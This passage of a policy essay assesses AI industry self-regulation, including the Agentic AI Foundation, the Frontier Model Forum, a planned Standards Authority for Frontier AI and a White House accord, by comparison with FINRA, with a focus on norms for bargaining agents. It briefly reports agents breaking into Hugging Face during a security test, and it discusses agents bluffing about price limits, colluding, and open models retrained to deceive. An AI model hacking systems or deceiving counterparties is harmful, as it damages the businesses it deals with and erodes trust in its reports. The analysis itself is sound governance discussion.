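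Even paying members have found it hard to take part. *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), a post on the foundation's own blog, said that many members had practical knowledge to offer but that the route to contributing had stayed "foggy". The post came six months after the launch, so the problem may have been temporary. Still, it shows that a long membership list isn't evidence that every member has a say.

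### Ten projects, all of them formats or tools

By 22 October 2026 the foundation hosted ten projects:

| Project | Origin | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Connections between agents and tools or data |
| goose | Block | An agent that works with any language model |
| AGENTS.md | OpenAI | A file of project instructions for coding agents |
| agentgateway | Solo.io | Secure routing of traffic among agents, models and tools |
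| Agent2Agent | Google | Messages between agents |
| Agent Router | The Envoy software project | A single connection to many models and tools |
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | Packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks |
| Open Responses | OpenAI | A common format for requests to models and their answers |
| OpenEnv | Hugging Face | A common way to connect agents to training environments |
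| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | Isolated spaces in which agents can carry out tasks |

Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox and Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, two of the four projects that arrived in October. Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models, had launched OpenEnv with Meta a year earlier. Alibaba, one of China's leading AI developers, joined the foundation as a Gold member during 2026. Xiaobin Xu, who heads development infrastructure at Alibaba, said the company did not want OpenSandbox's future "to be defined by a single company", EconoTimes reports. The foundation's technology chief, Manik Surtani, made the same argument in a speech, saying that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*).

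The two contributions show that wide membership brings in work from developers outside the Forum. But all ten projects are formats or software, and none sets a rule for how agents should treat each other in a deal, though they could carry such a rule. In OpenEnv, for example, each training environment defines how an agent's actions work and how the results are scored. Someone could build an environment in which agents buy and sell coffee, and score them on whether they keep their promises. Developers who trained their models in it would be teaching them a norm. But OpenEnv's format leaves the scoring to whoever builds the environment, so a developer could just as easily reward agents for taking the largest share.

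The latest version of MCP leaves a similar gap. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July changes. Previously, a server could open a session and use it to link one request to the next. Now every request carries the protocol information needed to process it, so any copy of the server can answer, which makes large services easier to run. In a sale, the companies' own software, not the protocol, has to keep track of which offer is still open.

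The July version also sets up a formal system of optional extensions, each with its own version number, so that developers can add features without enlarging the core. One extension handles long-running tasks, and another displays interactive forms and charts in a conversation. A standard marker for binding offers could in principle be added the same way, but the foundation's index of posts, news and projects, as it stood before the four October projects joined, lists no extension for binding offers or for responding to a breach.

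The Agentic Commerce working group, which covers how agents find products, negotiate and authorise payment, comes closest to the subject. Ilya Grigorik of Shopify chairs it, with Rahul Bansal of OpenAI as co-chair. Shopify's customers are merchants and ChatGPT's users are more often buyers, so the pairing might produce some balance between the two sides. But neither company represents a café that buys through its own agent. The foundation's index lists no published rule from the group. It includes an article on commerce protocols that divides the subject into discovery, authorisation, payment and fulfilment, without mentioning negotiation.

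One explanation is that formats are easier to agree on. At a summit in India in February, officials and companies discussing agent standards kept returning to cases where everyone gains from making the same choice, such as traffic signals, electrical plugs and red brake lights (Digital Watch, *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). There is no similarly neutral rule for dividing a $300 gain. Like other standards committees, the foundation may have kept to the parts on which its members could compromise.

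The foundation may simply never have tried to write rules of conduct, since it is only a year old and exists to host open-source projects. Its record is therefore fairly weak evidence that it couldn't write them, though it doesn't show any ability to do so.

### How long the work took

Speed is easier to measure than expertise, but neither body consistently publishes when it started work on a text, so the table uses the nearest public starting point. It compares the two bodies with the US government's Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to develop voluntary standards by consensus.

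| Work | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's first brief, on testing models by attacking them | Launch of the Forum, 26 July 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 3 months |
| Forum's agreement on sharing information | Launch of the Forum, 26 July 2023 | 28 March 2025 | 20 months |
| Forum's brief on agent security | Government request, 8 January 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 5 months |
| Foundation's MCP extension for interactive displays | Launch of the foundation, 9 December 2025 | 26 January 2026 | 7 weeks |
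| Foundation's new version of MCP | Previous version, 25 November 2025 | 28 July 2026 | 8 months |
| US Agent Standards Initiative | Government request, 8 January 2026 | Listening sessions planned for April 2026 | No standard after 3 months |

The foundation had already released a working extension while the government was still planning to ask schools, hospitals and financial firms about their difficulties. This comparison overstates the developers' advantage in speed, because a consensus standard needs the consent of everyone who will use it and a brief describing emerging practices doesn't. The government's initiative was also only a few months old, so its early dates can't show how long a finished standard takes.

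The seven-week extension also drew on earlier work. Anthropic and OpenAI built it on OpenAI's existing toolkit and an earlier community project, so much of the design work predated the foundation, although Nalley presents the extension as one of the foundation's early successes. The cooperation between the two companies was still notable. The four projects added in October had likewise already been public for nine to twelve months. The speed in these cases came from one or two companies, with the foundation providing a shared home afterwards.

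The dates offer little evidence that six companies reach agreement sooner than 300. Sharing information about safety was one of the Forum's founding aims, but its members took 20 months to sign an agreement. They had to protect trade secrets, comply with antitrust law and accept limits on how they used each other's information. The foundation, with far more members, produced a major new version of MCP in eight months. The two tasks are too different to compare fairly, but only the slower one required competitors to accept obligations to each other.

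Expertise explains more, particularly in the case of MCP. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, said it began as an internal project to solve a problem the company's own teams faced. Engineers who dealt with the problem every day could design a solution without waiting for a committee. Within a year, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol, and developers had published more than 10,000 servers for it. Rivals would probably not have adopted the design if it weren't useful. But part of its success must also come from the growing number of tools that worked with it, since each one gave the next developer another reason to join.

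Moving quickly also caused problems. MCP lets agents connect to servers they have never dealt with before, and Nalley acknowledges that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. The maintainers were still working on solutions more than a year after the first release. The July version removed the old sessions, so companies that relied on them had to change their systems. Software engineers can usually manage such changes. But if MCP had been a norm for dividing gains, early users might have paid unfair prices for 20 months before it was corrected, and an update could not have undone their losses.

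A better test is to compare bodies that worked on the same subject at about the same time. In its notes, the Forum cites three groups that published guidance on securing agents before its brief of June 2026. OWASP, a non-profit whose security projects are open to any volunteer, released a list of the ten main risks in agent applications on 9 December 2025, almost six months earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance followed in February and the Coalition for Secure AI in March. These dates show that guidance on agents can appear quickly without a small, closed membership. Because the documents differ in depth and purpose, the Forum's later date doesn't show that it worked inefficiently.

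Developers can also contribute their expertise to bodies they don't control. Google is giving its protocol for agent payments to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, people from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will work on payments, and Google and Mastercard supply technical contributions. Payment companies have their own interests and don't stand in for shoppers or small merchants, but this arrangement still uses the developer's knowledge while other companies lead the group. It could also work for a marker that shows when an offer is binding. A developer could supply a tested draft within months, and a body that includes buyers and sellers could decide whether to adopt it.

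Neither body's record supports the claim that it could quickly set a rule for dividing gains. Their quickest results were descriptions of existing practice and designs that rivals could adopt without giving up much. The information-sharing agreement took six companies 20 months, and agreeing on how much their customers' agents may take from each other would demand more of them.

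## The self-regulatory body planned in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum gives advice and the Agentic AI Foundation hosts software, so neither can do much to a company that ignores it. In 2026 three leading developers began planning a body modelled on a more powerful organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers in the United States and can put a firm out of business for breaking them. A group of AI developers with similar power could make a norm for how agents interact almost as binding as law.

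### How the plan developed

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the later plan to that proposal. Hassabis wanted the United States to lead the body and preferred it to a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a market note labelled as AI-generated. Government involvement still seemed likely then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator of this type, and argued that its success would depend on design choices they were already making.

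The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites unnamed people who said the three companies were discussing the body even before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. On 14 September, Gold (2026) noted in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

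That confirmation is the best-established fact about the body, and most of the other details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the report without independently verifying it.

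In Stan's account, the companies first sought a body under federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), also draws on The Information's unnamed sources. It attributes the delay to opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

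If this is right, the lack of oversight comes more from a failed negotiation than from principle, and the government might still step in later. But two companies with a large stake in AI would also have helped prevent public supervision of a body that neither of them was going to run.

Wallstreetcn reports that the working group had discussed possible leaders from both political parties, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Candidates for science adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone under consideration.

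Respected leaders could help the body win acceptance, but they wouldn't determine who controls it. A chief executive whom three companies can dismiss is in a weak position to penalise one of them. An adviser who sits on a board linked to a member would need to stand aside from some decisions.

The companies do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December 2026. Their reported timetable still had several weeks left, so this does not suggest that they have given up.

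### What the body would do, and to whom

According to Wallstreetcn, SAFA would have four main tasks. It would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments and decide what qualifications independent auditors need.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests but had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. A private body would need little authority if it only paid for more testing, but much more if it could also decide that a model had failed and thereby delay its release.

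SAFA's membership was also undecided. Its planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the initial exclusion would make it harder for open-source developers to help write the standards.

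There is a reasonable case for starting with three companies, since the founders make some of the most capable models and a small group can try out a testing standard on its own products before asking anyone else to meet it. The danger is that a developer that enters in the second round may have to meet benchmarks its competitors have already written. Its vote would also have much less influence than an early one, because the market can settle on one standard before it joins.

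All four reported tasks concern a model's safety and its developer's conduct. None covers how agents bargain, when their offers bind or what happens after a breach. A developer could do everything on the list and still release an agent that bluffs about its price limit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Unlike the plan for SAFA, this agreement is public, and the companies' chief executives appeared with Trump to talk about it.

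Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The companies promise internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it stays aligned, and oversight staff with enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems. The plan also sets broad requirements for outside assessment and asks for an independent board-level committee to review each company's own progress reports. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

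The White House announced no way to enforce any of this. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He said outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency handles deceptive business practices, so it would be a natural place for a café chain to complain about a dishonest purchasing agent.

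Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed a standards body, but the accord does not create one, which helps explain why he signed it. Each company controls its own models, chooses how to meet the four points and reports to a committee of its own board. The accord gives no one outside Meta the right to rule that it has failed to comply. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", which is compatible with either more self-regulation or a law.

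SAFA could supply some of what the accord lacks by deciding who is qualified to carry out the outside assessment that the accord asks for. Even together, the two would give the café chain no new protection when its agent negotiates. The accord's most relevant promise is to stop models from breaking into systems, which would cover an agent that stole the price limit from the roaster's computers but not one that got it by lying.

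### Where FINRA's authority comes from

FINRA, a private non-profit corporation funded largely by the firms it regulates, supervises more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers. Every part of its authority depends on federal law, so it may be a less promising model for AI developers than its private status and industry funding suggest.

First, membership is compulsory in practice. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a firm that trades securities for the public must, with narrow exceptions, join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only general one. A broker who dislikes FINRA's rules therefore generally can't leave and keep trading for the public.

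This is why FINRA's penalties work. A firm will pay a large fine if the alternative is losing its business. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar an individual from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay its customers another $12.6 million or so.

A voluntary body has no such hold on its members. Suppose membership is worth $10 million to a developer because some large customers require the body's certificate. The developer would probably pay a $5 million fine, but it might resign over a $50 million one. The body could still sue if the members' contract made the developer liable for what it did before it left. But the founders would first have to agree to that contract, and it wouldn't bind a developer that never joined.

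The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, supervises FINRA and limits how it can use this power. FINRA sends its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC must approve or reject a contested rule within 240 days of publishing it, although some minor changes take effect at once. It can also change or remove a FINRA rule on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA penalises can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

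Those 240 days are a rough upper limit on the delay that public supervision adds. Eight months is a long time for a new protocol feature to wait, but it is less than half the time the Frontier Model Forum took to agree on sharing information, and the Forum had no regulator to satisfy.

Courts have treated government supervision of private regulators as a real requirement. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body can't use power granted by Congress to end a company's business without government review. SAFA would avoid this objection only because Congress has granted it no power.

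By law, FINRA's rules must also aim to prevent fraud and protect investors, and they may not discriminate unfairly among customers or brokers. FINRA's by-laws require more public members than industry members on its board and reserve some of the industry seats for small firms.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade for the public | Undecided, with no law requiring it |
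| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not set out |
| Approval of rules | The SEC, usually after public comment | No government oversight |
| Appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | None described |
| Seats for outsiders | More public than industry members on the board | Not described |

SAFA's planners may fill some of these gaps without legislation, for example by giving outsiders most of the board seats and hiring retired judges to hear appeals. Compulsory membership and public supervision would require a law. Without them, SAFA would set standards of conduct for an industry, as FINRA does, but it would lack the compulsory membership that makes brokers obey FINRA and the supervision that lets the public restrain it.

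FINRA's history suggests how a voluntary body might gain authority over its industry. After the Supreme Court struck down an earlier system of industry codes in 1935, American investment bankers kept a voluntary organisation going. In 1938 Congress allowed such organisations to register with the SEC, and FINRA's main predecessor did so in 1939. Membership was still voluntary, but the law let the organisation forbid its members to give outside dealers better terms than they gave the general public. Dealers earned part of their income from discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983.

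For more than four decades, brokers used access to the market to bring outsiders under their rules. This is the closest precedent for developers whose agents would refuse to deal with agents that fail a test. But the brokers had the explicit permission of Congress, and a public regulator could overturn an unfair exclusion. The White House reportedly advised the developers to agree among themselves before the government became more involved, which might be the first step towards a similar arrangement. The brokers went from a voluntary organisation to a law in about three years, but the developers may wait much longer because Congress is at an impasse over AI.

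### What rules for agents would add

Some of FINRA's rules closely resemble interaction norms, although it wrote them for people and firms. One prohibits a firm from offering to trade at a stated price unless it is ready to trade at that price on the conditions it stated. A similar rule for agents would cover the message in which the café chain's agent writes that it could do $850. The agent could still test that price by adding that its owner must approve, but an offer without such a condition would bind the chain.

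Another FINRA rule covers breach of contract between firms. If a seller doesn't deliver securities on time, the buyer can give notice, buy them elsewhere and charge the seller for the loss. The remedy is proportionate and settles the dispute, because the buyer gets what it was promised and nobody has to be forced out of the market. It works well for shares because one share in a company is as good as another. Agents buying goods such as coffee, which is only roughly the same from one roaster to the next, would also need a rule on what counts as a fair substitute.

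FINRA is much more cautious about prices. It requires firms to charge their customers fair prices, and since 1943 it and its predecessor have used a 5% markup as a rough guide. A smaller markup can be unfair and a larger one acceptable, depending on factors such as how hard the security is to find. The guide covers only what a firm charges its own customers, not how two professionals who bargain with each other share a gain. The statute that gives FINRA its power also forbids it to fix minimum profits or set its members' commissions. So even FINRA, which the developers took as their model, has no authority to divide gains between brokers as a rule for splitting the $300 would between the roaster and the café chain.

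SAFA would have to change whom it covers before it could write rules on offers and breach. Its planners intend to select models by capability, which makes sense for dangers such as cyberattacks. But a purchasing agent doesn't need the most capable model, and even the cheap models in Lee's experiment sometimes kept prices high. Rules for commerce would have to cover the agents that trade, including those that run on small open-weight models.

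SAFA's tests would also need to change. Collusion can depend on the mix of models in a market, and whether a model keeps a promise may depend on the instructions a business gives it. SAFA would therefore need to test some agents after release, together with rivals' agents, and get the cooperation of the businesses that use them.

Incident reports could be the easiest place for SAFA to begin. It could count as incidents cases where an agent claims authority it doesn't have or breaks an agreement that its owner wanted it to keep. Developers often wouldn't know about these cases because the buyer, the seller and the marketplace hold the records, so SAFA would have to accept reports from those parties too. It would also have to distinguish broken agreements from ordinary commercial problems, such as a late delivery, and specialists in model security have no special ability to make that judgement.

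SAFA's reported task of turning voluntary promises into standards could also lead to rules for how agents deal with each other. If developers publicly promised that their agents would never lie about their authority to make a deal, SAFA could work out what that means in practice and how an auditor should check it. The six companies made no such promise in the Joint Commitment, so SAFA would not yet have one to work from.

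Finally, somebody would have to settle disputes. FINRA runs an arbitration service, and a customer can require a member firm to use it. A similar service for agents could hear the roaster's claim against the café chain, but most parties would be companies that use AI rather than develop it. SAFA could not require them to take part unless they agreed to arbitration in their contracts with a developer or a marketplace. If they did, SAFA would need buyers and sellers in its governance, because it would be judging their conduct as well as its members' models.

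Antitrust law limits the rules that competitors can set by themselves. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical or safety standard against the harm it does to competition, so a common marker for binding offers would probably be safe. But they condemn price-fixing between competitors without weighing its benefits, so any joint rule about what agents should charge would be very risky. Excluding other firms is also risky. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two nonmember firms in Texas and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, because its duties under the securities laws did not justify doing this without a fair hearing. A body with no government oversight would have even less justification for such an order.

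### The argument over self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue largely from the lack of an alternative. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals of an earlier congressional task force obsolete, with consensus "elusive". CAISI may lack the resources to do all the testing that new models need. A private body could therefore do useful work that nobody else would do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" on a path towards self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

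This argument is stronger for safety testing than for rules about commerce. There might be less testing of dangerous models without SAFA, but companies could still rely on contract law and marketplace terms if developers set no rule on binding offers.

Trump's remark about complexity is a version of the argument from expertise. But outsiders can examine a complex product if its maker gives them access, and the accord's promise of outside assessment depends on this. A model's complexity also doesn't prevent people from judging a deal. The café chain doesn't need to understand neural networks to see that it didn't get the delivery agreed for the third.

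Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. They could point to a recent security test in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model library Hugging Face. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the break-in, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If the report is accurate, another promise of internal controls wouldn't obviously have made the company act on those concerns.

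The accord's outside assessment and board committee, along with the qualifications SAFA would set for auditors, could partly address this problem. An outside auditor who can publish a warning is harder to ignore than an employee. But if the companies under audit control the body that decides who may audit them, they can pick friendly auditors. SAFA would be more convincing if people outside the industry chose the auditors, or if a developer could not replace an auditor who had criticised it.

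Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues in remarks quoted by Duball that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks, because developers make unsafe decisions that harm the public. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful even where no standard exists. It is already having some effect. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

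Liability is a weak remedy for small losses in dealings between agents. A café chain that pays $50 too much for coffee has little reason to sue, unlike a company whose systems have been broken into, and may never find out. Class actions can combine many small losses, but somebody first has to notice the pattern. A body that collected reports from many buyers could do that, and its findings might help them sue. Self-regulation can therefore support liability, provided that a developer can't use its certificate as a defence against every claim.

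According to Wallstreetcn, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubts that the new body, SAFA, will matter, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating an institution without solving the underlying problem. Three of the Forum's four founders are now planning another body, which makes the criticism somewhat more plausible. A supporter could reply that SAFA might test models or qualify auditors, which was never the Forum's job.

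If SAFA launches, observers will be able to check this. SAFA could publish its first test results, including the failures of its founders' models, and say what each founder had to change. For rules about agents, a useful early sign would be giving merchants and buyers the power to reject a draft rule on binding offers.

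## Developers left out: open-weight and Chinese companies

SAFA's planners expect to leave many open-source developers out of the first round. The Frontier Model Forum also lacks many open-source developers, though it has no rule against open weights. One of its members, Amazon, released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026), and Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published open models too.

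The Frontier Model Forum's six members are all American. The Chinese developers Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) do not belong, and neither does any company whose business centres on open weights, such as France's Mistral. There appears to be no public record of any of these companies applying or being refused, so it is unclear whether the members keep them out or they have never asked to join.

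### How widely people use the missing developers' models

Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that by March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models from Hugging Face's library 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models, including Mistral's, 163 million times. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total, and its lead then grew. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives Qwen about 2 billion Hugging Face downloads for the year to August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion, which Fortune (2026) reported, includes other platforms.

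Downloads are a poor measure of how many agents run on a model. An automated test may fetch the same small model hundreds of times, while a company may download a large one once and use it for every customer.

Traffic is more informative. OpenRouter, a service that lets software send requests to many developers' models through one connection, counts the tokens (fragments of text) that models read and write. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53%. Two versions of one DeepSeek model processed 38% of all the traffic. The three American models in the top nine processed 9% in total, and one of those came from Nvidia, which isn't in the Forum. Forum members' share was therefore below 47%, even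 if they made every model outside the top nine.

These positions change quickly. At the start of the year, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described the adoption of Kimi and Z.ai's models as quite limited. By early December, the weekly top ten in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* included two of Z.ai's GLM models, with 16 trillion tokens between them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 5 trillion, compared with almost 10 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5. No Qwen or Mistral model made the top ten, but many of Qwen's users probably run it on their own machines, where nobody else can count the traffic.

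OpenRouter's data also exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms and private installations, according to Yicai Global. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the figures probably understate the members' share of business use. Shares of spending also differ from shares of traffic. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on software implementation, the task on which OpenRouter's customers spend most, and Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1%. A company that lets an agent spend its money may well pay for a more expensive model, so spending could be a better guide than traffic to which models purchasing agents use, although these figures cover programming.

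### How far behind they are

In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. In the spring, it found a smaller gap in general ability, with the best open-weight models trailing by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

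A developer seven months behind the leaders would normally still pass the Forum's test for frontier models, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek are missing.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for these tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Amazon's results for Ergo and its competitors follow the same pattern. The first two columns of scores cover public benchmarks, one for agents and one for software engineering, and the third covers private tasks from Amazon's businesses.

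| Model | Weights | AutomationBench-AA | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 70.0 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 62.2 | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 57.8 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 69.5 | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 68.5 | 71.2 | 80.8 |

Kimi beats Claude Opus 5.5 on both public benchmarks but trails it by almost 27 points on Amazon's private one. Amazon's tasks may suit Amazon's own model, but that wouldn't explain this difference between Kimi and Claude. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) also puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a separate index.

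None of these benchmarks measures bargaining. But if stronger models still get better prices, as they did in the trading experiments, the excluded developers' customers would tend to pay more when buying from members' customers and receive less when selling to them.

### How often members' agents would meet outsiders

No one seems to have published a count of deals between agents that shows which developer's model each agent runs on, so any estimate has to start from market shares. Suppose a share *m* of all agents run on members' models, and agents meet at random. Then a member's agent meets an outsider's agent in a share 1 − *m* of its deals, and a share 1 − *m*² of all deals involve at least one outsider's agent.

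If *m* is 47%, OpenRouter's upper limit, a member's agent would meet an outsider's in 53% of its deals, and 78% of all deals would involve at least one outsider. If members ran 90% of agents, these figures would be 10% and 19%. Even a consortium with most of the market would regularly need its rules to work with agents its members didn't build.

Leaving these developers out would matter most in international trade, because people tend to use models from their own region (Hugging Face, 2026). A café chain in Chicago and a local roaster might both use American models, but if the roaster buys beans from an exporter in Yunnan, the exporter's agent may well run on Qwen. A shared rule would be especially useful in international trade because it is hard to sue a foreign supplier over a broken promise.

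Developers outside the group might also set their own conventions. DeepSeek's 38% of OpenRouter's traffic is close to the 40% of each side that was enough to tip the market in the coffee example. The comparison is rough, because OpenRouter's figure counts tokens rather than deals and covers only part of the market. Still, the group's members would be unwise to assume that everyone else will have to adopt their rule.

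### Why a developer's promise may not bind an open model

Suppose Moonshot promised that Kimi would never lie about a price limit. It could train the model to refuse to lie, and the copy on its own servers would mostly do so. But the roaster can download the weights, run Kimi in its own office and instruct it to bluff. If Kimi refused, the roaster could train it further on negotiations in which the agent bluffs, until it usually bluffed too. Moonshot wouldn't see any of this and couldn't recall the copy.

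Open-weight developers encourage people to adapt their models, partly because adaptation helps the models spread. When Moonshot announced that it would release the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, it had stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that open weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines and modify it.

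Testing every adapted model would be impractical because there are so many. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with about 180 to 210 more appearing every day, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. At 3,000 trials per model, which is enough to rule out all but very rare breaches, testing 200 new models would take 600,000 trials a day. Most of these models will never negotiate anything, so a tester could wait until somebody uses one in trade. But admitting Alibaba to the consortium would not bring in the thousands of people who adapt its models. According to Hugging Face, independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

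Forum members have the same problem with their own open models. Amazon advertises Ergo as a model that customers can adapt with their own data. If Amazon promised that Ergo would never bluff, a retailer could undo that promise as easily as the roaster could undo Moonshot's. Since several members publish open weights themselves, the difficulty of holding open models to a promise is a weak reason to exclude other developers that publish them.

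Closed models don't fully solve the problem either, because customers write the instructions, and the same model may trade honestly or deceptively depending on them. But a developer that runs the model itself has more control. It can train the model to reject certain instructions, and customers can't undo that training. It can also close the account of a company that breaks its terms. It could compare the $1,000 limit in the chain's instructions with what the agent tells the roaster, although few companies would want their AI supplier to read their negotiations.

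Another approach is to check the deal instead of the model. A marketplace could reject any offer that lacks the owner's digital signature and an expiry time. It could also release competing offers together and hold the buyer's money until the coffee arrives. These measures work whether the roaster uses Claude, a retrained Kimi or a person at a keyboard. They also put the obligation on the owner, whom a court can reach, so the developer doesn't have to promise anything.

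Checks made when agents deal with each other work well for binding offers and delivery, but less well for honesty. If the chain's agent says it can't go above $800, the marketplace can't know that the real limit is $1,000. The marketplace could require buyers to register their limits beforehand, but a chain that planned to bluff would register $800 and raise it later. The model's training therefore still matters for honesty rules, and a promise from the developer of a closed model is more reliable than one from the developer of a model that anyone can retrain.

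### The reasons for keeping the group small

Security is the best reason for a closed group. Forum members tell each other about flaws that attackers could use, and a leak could do serious harm. The leading American developers may also have more to lose from sharing what they know. In British and American tests of cyberattack ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

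Interaction norms don't need this secrecy, and most wouldn't work if they were kept secret. A developer can't train a model to recognise the marker for a binding offer without knowing what the marker is. The consortium would have to protect only its test items and any newly discovered tricks. A small security group could handle those while everyone else worked on the norms.

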